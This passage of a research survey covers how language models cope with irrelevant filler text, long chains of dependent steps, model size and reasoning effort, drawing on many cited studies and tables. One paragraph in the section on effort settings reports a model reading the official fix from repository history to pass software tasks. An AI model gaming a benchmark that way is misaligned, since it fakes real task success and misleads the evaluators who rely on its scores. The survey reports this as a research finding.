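Du and colleagues found large losses from empty filler, and Zheng and colleagues found almost none. Du and colleagues used more filler. Their shortest had 3,750 tokens, more than six times as many as the control in QMFOL. At that length, spaces lowered Llama's scores by 7 points on average, compared with 27 at 30,000 tokens. Du and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are small and don't think before answering, while Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, which does think first. Du and colleagues usually put the filler between the facts and the question, while Zheng and colleagues added it after a complete problem.

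In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested recent thinking models with much more filler. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, marked as old data, before each of 400 olympiad-level math problems, and kept each problem in one piece.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after the plays | Change in thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
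| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |

All five lost accuracy, by 2.5 to 10 points, so thinking doesn't make a model immune to long irrelevant inputs. But they lost less than Llama and Mistral did on average with half as much filler. In repeated runs on 30 of the problems, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones.

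The models also reasoned less with the plays in the prompt, and most of the reduction was in checking. On easier math problems, adding the plays only reduced the tokens Qwen3.5-27B used before first stating a possible answer from 574 to 516, but it reduced the total reasoning from 4,689 tokens to 2,545. Rodionov and colleagues read through the reasoning and found no sign that the plays had confused the models. At most, a model remarked that the plays were irrelevant and continued with the problem.

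In a further experiment, Rodionov and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, the model from QMFOL's padding control. They took reasoning that was almost finished, cut the last 64 tokens and had the model continue with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. Within the next 64 tokens, the model ended its reasoning 21% of the time with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. Since short filler had only a slight effect, the 600 tokens in QMFOL may have been too few to show one.

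Reduced checking explains only part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues took the reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had produced after reading the plays and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the prompt, and to 71.8% when they were removed. The model started from the same reasoning in both cases, so the irrelevant text must also have made the checks shorter or less effective.

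### Why related distractors do more harm

A model can ignore a Shakespeare play as soon as it recognizes it, but a distractor rule in QMFOL takes more work because the model has to check the rule's conditions first, as it does with CogniLoad's irrelevant statements. Related text is also likely to attract more attention weight. If the model mistakenly uses a related distractor in a calculation, it still gets a plausible number, whereas a row of spaces doesn't suggest any answer.

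Text isn't harmful in this way just because it shares a topic with the problem. Levy and colleagues expected book excerpts to be easier to ignore than paragraphs from other questions of the same type, but the excerpts mostly hurt performance more. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with olympiad theorems and their proofs, accuracy barely changed, going from 64.0% to 63.5% for gpt-oss-120b and from 67.8% to 68.0% for Qwen3.5-27B.

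The related text in both experiments was unconnected to the specific problem. Levy and colleagues left out any paragraph that mentioned a person from the question, and the theorems were not chosen to fit the problems. But distractors in GSM-DC, GSM-∞ and QMFOL refer to the same quantities or properties as the solution. This connection probably matters more than the text's subject.

Qwen3.5-27B was tested both ways. On logic problems, twenty misleading distractor rules, about 600 tokens in all, lowered its accuracy by 9 points. On olympiad math, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, about a hundred times as much text, lowered its accuracy by 7 points. The problems are too different for more than a rough comparison.

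Text that the model has to act on can lower accuracy even more than irrelevant text. When Rodionov and colleagues put two independent olympiad problems in one message, Gemini 3 Flash solved 67% of them, compared with 80% after 64,000 tokens of plays. The model has to solve the second problem too, so it isn't a distractor, but it adds far less text than the plays.

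## Errors over many dependent steps

A model can fail a task even if it has little to remember and nothing to ignore, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. If the error rate is low and the same at every step, that rate predicts how long a task the model can finish. Tests with running sums, puzzles and chains of logic show that a constant error rate explains some failures on long tasks, but that models also fail on tasks with very few steps.

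### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, its step accuracy. If errors are independent, the chance of *t* correct steps in a row is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. The horizon length *H* is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level *s*. Setting *p*<sup>*H*</sup> = *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

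The table shows how many steps a model can take before its chance of a faultless run falls to 50%, 80% or 99%.

| Step accuracy | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can understate progress. The formula also implies that, at any step accuracy, the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model that finishes 693-step tasks half the time can therefore do only about 10 steps with 99% reliability.

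Under the formula, doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one length should succeed 81% of the time at twice that length, 66% at four times and 43% at eight times. This is a quick way to check whether real results fit the formula.

The formula makes three assumptions:

- Step accuracy is constant, so step 500 is as reliable as step 1.
- Errors are independent. In practice some problems are harder than others, so errors cluster in certain runs and leave more faultless runs than the average accuracy would suggest.
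- Nothing corrects an error. In practice a model may notice its mistake, software may check or vote on each step, or a later update may overwrite the wrong value, as often happens in CogniLoad.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that consists almost entirely of repetition. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The model only has to execute these steps, because the dictionary provides the knowledge it needs and the words provide the plan.

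They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them think before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made one in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would take 69 turns to reach that point. Reaching it in 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of only about 95.5%, so Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate after its first turn.

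Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by scoring each update separately, whether or not the previous total was right. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Some of the early decline may come from the arithmetic getting harder. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires only a lookup, and later totals have more digits. But the models did much better when tested on lookups or additions alone.

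### When errors cause more errors

Accuracy per turn might also decline because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Past mistakes can't explain a decline that occurs when every earlier answer is correct. Because the history stays equally long as the share of wrong answers rises, any resulting drop in accuracy can't be due to length.

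Both causes lowered accuracy. With a correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, even in these three. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a list full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong one. Hu and Lewis found a similar effect when they inserted errors into a model's earlier n-back answers.

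Qwen3 models with thinking did not show the effect. They were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct results instead of likely continuations. Another is that their reasoning from earlier turns is deleted, so each turn starts fresh. Their reasoning did not refer to their earlier totals, which suggests that they may have added up all the words again each time. Old mistakes would then not affect new answers, but each turn would take more work than the last.

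Prompting models to write out their steps did not stop them from self-conditioning, and asking them to check their answers helped only partly. Removing the earlier history reduced the effect in non-thinking models.

However, self-conditioning can't explain Qwen3-32B's short horizon, because a run fails at its first error, and before then the model has no mistakes of its own to imitate. Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake, in jobs where the remaining work still has value. If an agent has to file 500 records, one wrong entry does little damage by itself, but it makes further wrong entries more likely.

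### Two thousand additions in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and asked only for the final total. They looked for the largest number of words a model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, handled more than 100. The table gives the results for four other reasoning models from 2025, with the error rates that the horizon formula implies.

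| Model | Words at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps and look almost identical. The 80% threshold is stricter than the usual 50%. If the formula holds, GPT-5's 50% horizon would be about 6,800 words.

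These figures measure how many lookups and additions a model can do without leaving a mistake in the total. They don't measure reasoning length, because a sum, like Leo's total, can be worked out in any order. Repeatedly adding in pairs would take only 12 rounds for 2,176 words. A model can also add the words in small groups and recheck any group that looks wrong. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task can be done in parallel and propose more sequential ones. The number of operations a model manages here doesn't carry over to other tasks, since GPT-5 failed about a quarter of CogniLoad's puzzles with 250 statements.

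### Apple's puzzles and the collapse

A few months earlier, researchers at Apple had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from long tasks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves.
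- In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a single line have to swap sides.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi. The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. They solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which was around 8 or 9 disks in Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way.

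### Did the models run out of room?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, while the output limit for Claude and DeepSeek was 64,000. Some models stopped early and wrote that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models answered correctly in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

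Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The original test had marked models wrong for failing to solve these puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The collapse remained, because it starts at sizes where the solution fits easily within the output limit. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they misjudged how much they could write. But with 10 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 100 of 1,023. Stopping early to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list, so it doesn't explain an illegal move.

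The program shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out by hand. Sinha and colleagues also attribute the collapse to execution, because the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying an algorithm didn't help. For Tower of Hanoi, that fits this interpretation, because the models probably knew the algorithm already. To rule out prior knowledge as the explanation, they repeated the test on the less familiar Checker Jumping and again found no benefit. However, the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search that backs up from dead ends. It doesn't specify the moves, so the models still had to find the solution, and the result is weak evidence that models can't follow instructions.

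### Was the collapse just compounding?

Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of solving the puzzle if the error rate per move is constant. Accuracy plotted against disks can therefore drop suddenly even when the error rate stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9 disks. Squaring its 8-disk success rate predicts 3.3% at 9 disks, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts. A constant error rate of about one move in 150 would produce this collapse.

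Shojaee and colleagues argue against a related explanation, that random sampling of tokens causes the errors. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when it always chose the most likely token. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause, but errors could still compound, since the most likely token can also be wrong once in every 150 moves.

Other results do conflict with a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins by moving the top 10 disks to the third peg, which is exactly the 10-disk puzzle, so the first 1,023 moves are identical. The number of steps taken therefore can't explain the earlier failure. The larger puzzle must have changed how the model approached the task. It may have reasoned less carefully, although the drop in reasoning near the limit was milder in Claude than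 in o3-mini.

River Crossing is an even clearer exception. With three pairs it takes only 11 moves, but the models mostly failed, often by the fourth move, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Tower of Hanoi follows a fixed routine, but each river crossing requires checking who would be left with whom and looking ahead for dead ends. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may also have seen fewer River Crossing puzzles in training.

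### Reruns and newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each setting. They split Tower of Hanoi into stages. In each prompt, they gave the model the current position and asked for only the next few moves, so no answer came near the output limit. The model still failed at around 8 disks.

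They conclude that both output limits and the models' reasoning were at fault. But splitting the task into stages doesn't stop errors from compounding, because each of the 255 moves is still a chance to make a mistake. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most of these runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without making progress, which is a failure of planning rather than execution.

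In River Crossing, the puzzles with the longest solutions were among the easiest. With a four-person boat, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs, which takes almost 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. This is probably because the four-person boat allows a simple routine. One pair stays with the boat and takes the other pairs across one at a time, so every actor is always with their own agent. The three-person boat allows no such routine, so the model has to search for a solution.

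In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on nine kinds of puzzle at up to six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%. They were also the only models that did well throughout River Crossing. All six models solved the first two levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at the fourth.

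Lawsen's objection applies here too. Utsho and colleagues count an answer as a collapse if it is unfinished or unreadable when the token budget runs out, so some of the collapses may reflect too small a budget. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview date from the second half of 2025, and the models of late 2026 may score higher.

### Long chains with one fact to remember

Much weaker models appear to follow long chains of logic without difficulty. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models a list of rules of the form "if A then B," "if B then C" and so on, with random names in place of the letters. They told the models that the first statement was true and asked whether the last one was true, false or indeterminate. At 128 steps, 14 models got at least 95% of their valid trials right, and the other two got 85% and 70%.

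The low working-memory load may be one reason. The solver needs to remember only the latest statement it has established and find the one rule that starts with it, so it never has to choose between next steps.

But the correct answer to every one of these problems was "true", so a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100%. The same applies to a second set of problems, which had four-step chains and up to 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt.

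In a third set of problems, Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted part of the chain and counted only "indeterminate" as correct. The seven instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long chain of thought, got one of 840 such problems right and usually answered "true." All seven had scored 100% on the 128-step chains, where a 128-token output limit left no room to write out the steps. Some made errors when the prompt contained many irrelevant rules, so not all of them were giving the same answer regardless of the input. Still, their perfect scores are little evidence that they followed the chains.

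The evidence is better for the nine reasoning models. They had room to write out the steps, and they recognized between 7.5% and 72.5% of the contradictions, so they could give an answer other than "true." One of them, gpt-oss-20b, solved all 18 of the 128-step chains it finished and 72.5% of the problems with contradictions. The models weren't instructed to answer "indeterminate" when premises conflict, which may partly explain the low scores on contradictions. Removing one rule from the middle of a chain would be a better control, because "true" would no longer follow from the rules.

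### The same number of steps with different loads

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted the formula *p*<sup>*N*</sup> to three tasks with 5 to 50 steps:

- In the variable task, the model tracks seven variables that hold different digits while instructions shift them or set one from another.
- In the grid task, it rotates, shifts and swaps the numbers in a 3 × 3 grid.
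- In the alliance task, each step adds an alliance or a rivalry among ten agents, and the model has to work out every relationship that follows from it.

They tested five non-reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 on 40 problems for each task and length. The table shows the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task | Fitted step accuracy | 50% horizon | Measured accuracy, 5 steps | Measured accuracy, 50 steps |
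|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 98.7% | 53 steps | 98% | 55% |
| Grid | 92.9% | 9 | 58% | 10% |
| Alliances | 86.3% | 5 | 35% | 5% |

The same model's horizon was about ten times as long on the variable task as on the alliance task. One new alliance can change many of the 45 relationships among ten agents, and the next step depends on all of them. The difference in horizon fits the idea that a high working-memory load makes each step less reliable, but each step in the alliance task also takes more work, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects.

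The variable results fit the squaring rule reasonably well. Claude solved 80% of the problems at 25 steps, so the rule predicts 64% at 50 steps. It solved 55%, and with 40 problems per length, that gap could easily be chance.

The other two tasks fit the formula less well. In the alliance task, a horizon of 5 steps is too long, since accuracy at 5 steps was only 35%. In the grid task, the formula predicts 2.5% accuracy at 50 steps, but Claude solved 10% of the problems. Some long problems may be easier than others, for example because their operations partly cancel out. A model can also make a mistake and still reach the correct answer. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct answers came from steps that contained an error, and for Claude's alliance problems the share was 56%.

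Chapra and colleagues call their formula optimistic because an early error makes later ones more likely. But errors after the first can't change whether a run is faultless, which is also the problem with blaming self-conditioning for a short horizon. On the long grid problems, the formula was too pessimistic.

They also tested whether more writing would help with the alliances. At 15 steps, Claude solved none of 20 problems, with or without an instruction to restate every agent's beliefs after each step. But the instruction added only about five tokens per step, so it hardly changed what the model wrote. Labeling a fixed slot for each agent raised accuracy to 20%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a full written record would be useless.

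### When step count alone causes failure

Step count alone explains failures when each step is easy, the next step is always clear, the number of facts to track stays the same and nothing corrects mistakes. The failures then come only from the error rate the model already has on short tasks. Claude's results on the variables come close to this pattern.

A tester can check whether the number of steps alone explains the drop in accuracy by measuring accuracy at one length and at twice that length. If accuracy at the longer length is well below the square of accuracy at the shorter one, something besides the number of steps has made the task harder. The context may have become too long, or the model may have more facts to track or may reason less carefully. If accuracy is well above the square, either the model reaches some correct answers despite mistakes or by lucky guesses, or the problems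 vary in difficulty.

This check is unnecessary for River Crossing with three pairs. The solution takes 11 moves, and a model that fails by the fourth has a problem with individual moves. A shorter puzzle of the same kind would only partly hide that problem.

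## What larger models and more thinking time change

When a model fails on a long task, the user can switch to a larger model or let the same model think for longer. Larger models do better under almost every kind of demand, though the effect of size is hard to separate from that of training. More thinking helps most when a task has many updates or steps, and less when the input is long. Beyond a certain point, more thinking mainly adds cost and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

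### Bigger models on CogniLoad

Kaiser and colleagues tested two families of models at three sizes each. The Qwen3 models have 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of GPT-5 and its nano and mini versions, but their names indicate their order by size. The table shows accuracy in percent for the shortest and longest puzzles, and for the easiest and hardest.

| Model | *N* = 20 | *N* = 250 | Drop | *d* = 1 | *d* = 10 | Drop |
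|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 | 18 | 9 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 23 | 48 | 68 | 22 | 46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82 | 26 | 56 | 76 | 28 | 48 |
| GPT-5 nano | 75 | 25 | 50 | 76 | 21 | 55 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96 | 44 | 52 | 92 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 76 | 24 | 100 | 82 | 18 |
| Guessing | 19 | 19 | 0 | 33 | 9–10 | 23–24 |

In both families, each larger model beat the smaller ones in every column. Moving from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 mini raised accuracy by 47 points on the hardest puzzles but only 19 on the longest. Moving from mini to the full GPT-5 added 14 points on the hardest and 32 on the longest. Length therefore remained a problem after difficulty had become a smaller one, which is to be expected if the longest puzzles take the most work.

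Increasing model size reduced wrong answers more than token overflows. On the longest puzzles, GPT-5 mini gave 144 wrong values in the requested format and ran out of tokens 42 times, while GPT-5 gave 52 wrong values and ran out 32 times. At *d* = 10, wrong values fell from 63 to 21, but overflows went from 27 to 29. A larger model can carry out each step more reliably and still need more tokens than the limit allows to write the steps down.

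### Why a better model can have a steeper drop

Qwen3-1.7B lost the fewest points as puzzles got longer, but only because it started near the guessing rate. For a fairer comparison, the following figures are corrected for lucky guesses, as before. Qwen3-8B worked out 64% of the shortest puzzles and 5% of the longest, and Qwen3-32B worked out 78% and 8%. The figures are 95% and 31% for GPT-5 mini, and 100% and 70% for GPT-5.

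The length coefficient in Kaiser and colleagues' formula gets steeper as the models improve, from −2.43 for GPT-5 nano to −3.96 for GPT-5 mini and −5.11 for GPT-5. This happens because the formula uses log-odds, which change a lot when accuracy drops slightly from near 100%. Between 20 and 100 statements, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 100% to 96%, but its errors rose from 1 to 13 in 350. Kaiser and colleagues advise instead comparing the lengths at which predicted accuracy falls to 50%, which are 36, 164 and 383 statements for the three models. For Qwen3, this length is 31 statements at 8 billion parameters and 54 at 32 billion, so quadrupling the parameters increased it by about three quarters.

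Even in that comparison, some of the apparent effect of size may come from training. Four 32-billion-parameter models that Kaiser and colleagues tested scored 82%, 78%, 76% and 57% on the shortest puzzles. Qwen3-8B, a quarter of their size, scored 71%, higher than the weakest of them. Models in one family can also differ in their training data and in how much they write before answering.

### Size and the other limits

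There is little sign that size alone protects against misleading text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to 11 existing tests. The most harmful were "hard negatives," passages that a language model wrote to suit each question without helping to answer it. Lee and colleagues report that hard negatives cut the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 81%. However, that average is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and the model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average fell by 45%.

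By the same ordinary average, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B each lost 36%, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 26% and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 29%. The Qwen comparison is imperfect because Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The type of task mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84% to 33% on questions it had to answer from several documents, but only from 88% to 83% on competition math, where a false passage is less likely to be mistaken for evidence.

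The best evidence on how model size changes the effects of input length and step count comes from experiments described earlier. Large models from 2024 mostly lost less accuracy than small ones when the input contained blank filler, and larger models kept a running sum for more turns before their first mistake.

### Thinking helps with updates and steps

Models nearly solved *WMIP*'s short problems when they wrote out their steps, and thinking let them add up far longer lists of numbers. Newer tests give similar results. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tests Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 with thinking on and off, using questions about information that changes as a text progresses. Thinking helped most, by 15.4%, on questions that require the model to combine several facts and follow several states at once. It helped by 8.0% on counting questions, which involve a single state. This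 fits the idea that thinking relieves working-memory load, but the questions with several states also take more steps.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) suggests that written steps help models keep track of their progress. Models had to count relevant records scattered through a long prompt, and thinking models did so by listing the records one at a time. A probe could read the current count from the models' internal vectors 98% of the time with thinking and 46% without. Keeping a clear count may prevent a model from skipping a record or counting it twice.

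The gains from more thinking vary by model and task. *GIM* (2026), a test that mixes several kinds of reasoning, measures in log-odds how much a model improves when its thinking level is raised. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 from low to high, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into about 72%, and GPT-5.4 gained 0.62. Moving from low to medium improved results by 0.42 on average for spatial tasks, but only 0.17 for tasks built around constraints. Thinking may therefore help less when many conditions must hold together than when a model can update values one by one.

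### Thinking helps less with long inputs

*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn from new material in the prompt. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. GPT-5.2 gained nothing or did worse in several categories. At every effort level, accuracy fell as the context grew longer.

*LEAPS* (2026) tested models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. As inputs grew longer, fact recall changed little, but state tracking declined steadily. Thinking models from four families generally did no better than the base models they were built from, and often used most of their output token limit on reasoning. The base models had also received less training, so this comparison is less clean than switching thinking on and off in one model. Long inputs may also make models think less, since Rodionov and colleagues found that models reasoned less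 when the prompt contained irrelevant plays.

### What the highest effort settings buy

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at different effort settings. Higher effort usually increased the number of tasks solved, but each model also failed some tasks that it had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at its "high" setting but 73 at "xhigh", because it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before.

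Chance could easily produce this result, because Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. The experiment therefore shows that a setting with a higher average score can still fail a task that a setting with less thinking solves, but it doesn't show that extra thinking harms particular tasks.

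Cost, by contrast, clearly rose. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, raising reasoning effort from low to xhigh increased the average number of model calls per task from 14.7 to 28.4 and the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. On tasks that the related model GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 with low effort, apparently because it replaced private thinking with extra actions.

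On the software tasks, some of the gain from higher effort came from the model finding the answer instead of working it out. The project files included the history of later changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

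Having a model review its answer also doesn't reliably improve it. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests judgment at turning points in research projects. The researchers had five models review their answers twice, without telling them whether the answers were right. The first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, and average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0%. The second corrected 264 and introduced 305, and accuracy fell to 42.3%. In a separate comparison, raising effort from low to maximum improved the results of four of the models, but OpenAI's Sol fell from 36.1% to 29.2%.

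### Tasks on which more thinking lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they think more. In one task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have, which is always two.

The researchers compared shorter and longer thinking in two ways. They either asked for smaller or larger budgets, or collected five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% when they asked for more thinking. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did not fall in this way, but when they ranked its answers to questions with five distractors, the shortest were right 70% of the time and the longest 30%. The accuracy of OpenAI's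 o3 was fairly stable, and it improved with larger budgets when the distractors were pieces of Python code.

The written reasoning showed models trying to use every detail in the prompt. Some also mistook an easy question for a famous hard one. For example, a model told that a room of *n* people has a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday and asked how many rooms there are might start solving the birthday paradox instead of answering "one." The o3 model did better on such questions when more distractors hid the resemblance to the famous problem.

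Gema and colleagues found a related problem when they asked models to predict students' grades. As Claude Opus 4 thought longer, its predictions depended less on study hours, the best guide to the real grades, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely prevented this.

These results come from tasks the researchers designed to expose the problem. On ordinary arithmetic tests, and on GSM-IC, an older test with irrelevant sentences, accuracy stayed high as models thought longer. In *QMFOL*, thinking greatly reduced the harm distractors did to DeepSeek-V3.2. The nine models Gema and colleagues tested also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Results for 2026 models support a weaker conclusion, that the highest effort setting is not always the best.

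### Does long reasoning cause errors or follow from them?

Ranking answers by length can't show that the extra thinking caused the errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may keep writing when its results don't fit together. Lee and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer on prompts with distractors has the same limitation, since harder questions also take longer.

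Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found signs that errors often come before the reasoning grows long. They divided a small model's reasoning on competition math into segments and had Gemini 3 Pro mark the invalid ones, with people checking its work. More than 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning happened in the first 30% of the text, and wrong attempts ran much longer than right ones. The 30% figure overstates how early the errors were, because it measures position as a share of the whole text. An error in segment 10 is halfway through a 20-segment attempt but only a tenth of the way through a 100-segment one.

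Interrupting a model gives more direct evidence that longer reasoning can do harm. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off reasoning after each step and made the model answer immediately. On MathVista, a test of math questions with images, the model VL-Rethinker gave the right answer at some point on 84.9% of the questions but ended with it on only 73.0%. It therefore lost a correct answer on 11.9% of the questions by continuing to reason.

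Some of these early successes were probably lucky guesses, since a model that answers after every step gets many chances to be right. Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet models lost correct answers on 11% of those and 24% of open-ended ones. They also found such losses in Qwen3 and InternS1 on text-only questions. But stopping at the first right answer requires knowing which answer is right, and the simple early-stopping methods they tested saved tokens without preventing the losses. The best stopping point also depends on the model. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), extra thinking kept helping R1-32B beyond the length at which it stopped helping s1-32B.

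The last part of a chain of thought may have little effect on the answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) altered one step at a time, deleted everything after it and measured how much the model's confidence in the right answer fell. The effect peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and then dropped. But they tested only three small models from 2024 or earlier, and some chains were very short. In grade-school math, the peak came at step 5 of 6. The result is therefore weak evidence that the last quarter of a modern model's 10,000-token trace is useless.

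### Are long-reasoning errors random?

If a model makes a different mistake on each attempt, trying again may help. If it makes the same mistake every time, more attempts will only repeat it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by collecting at least 30 answers to each question and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

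Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. If bias<sup>2</sup> is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, the error is 0.4 and the error-incoherence is 75%.

In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were about equally accurate but more incoherent, meaning their errors were more random. Raising the reasoning budget had a different effect from this natural variation in length. Accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

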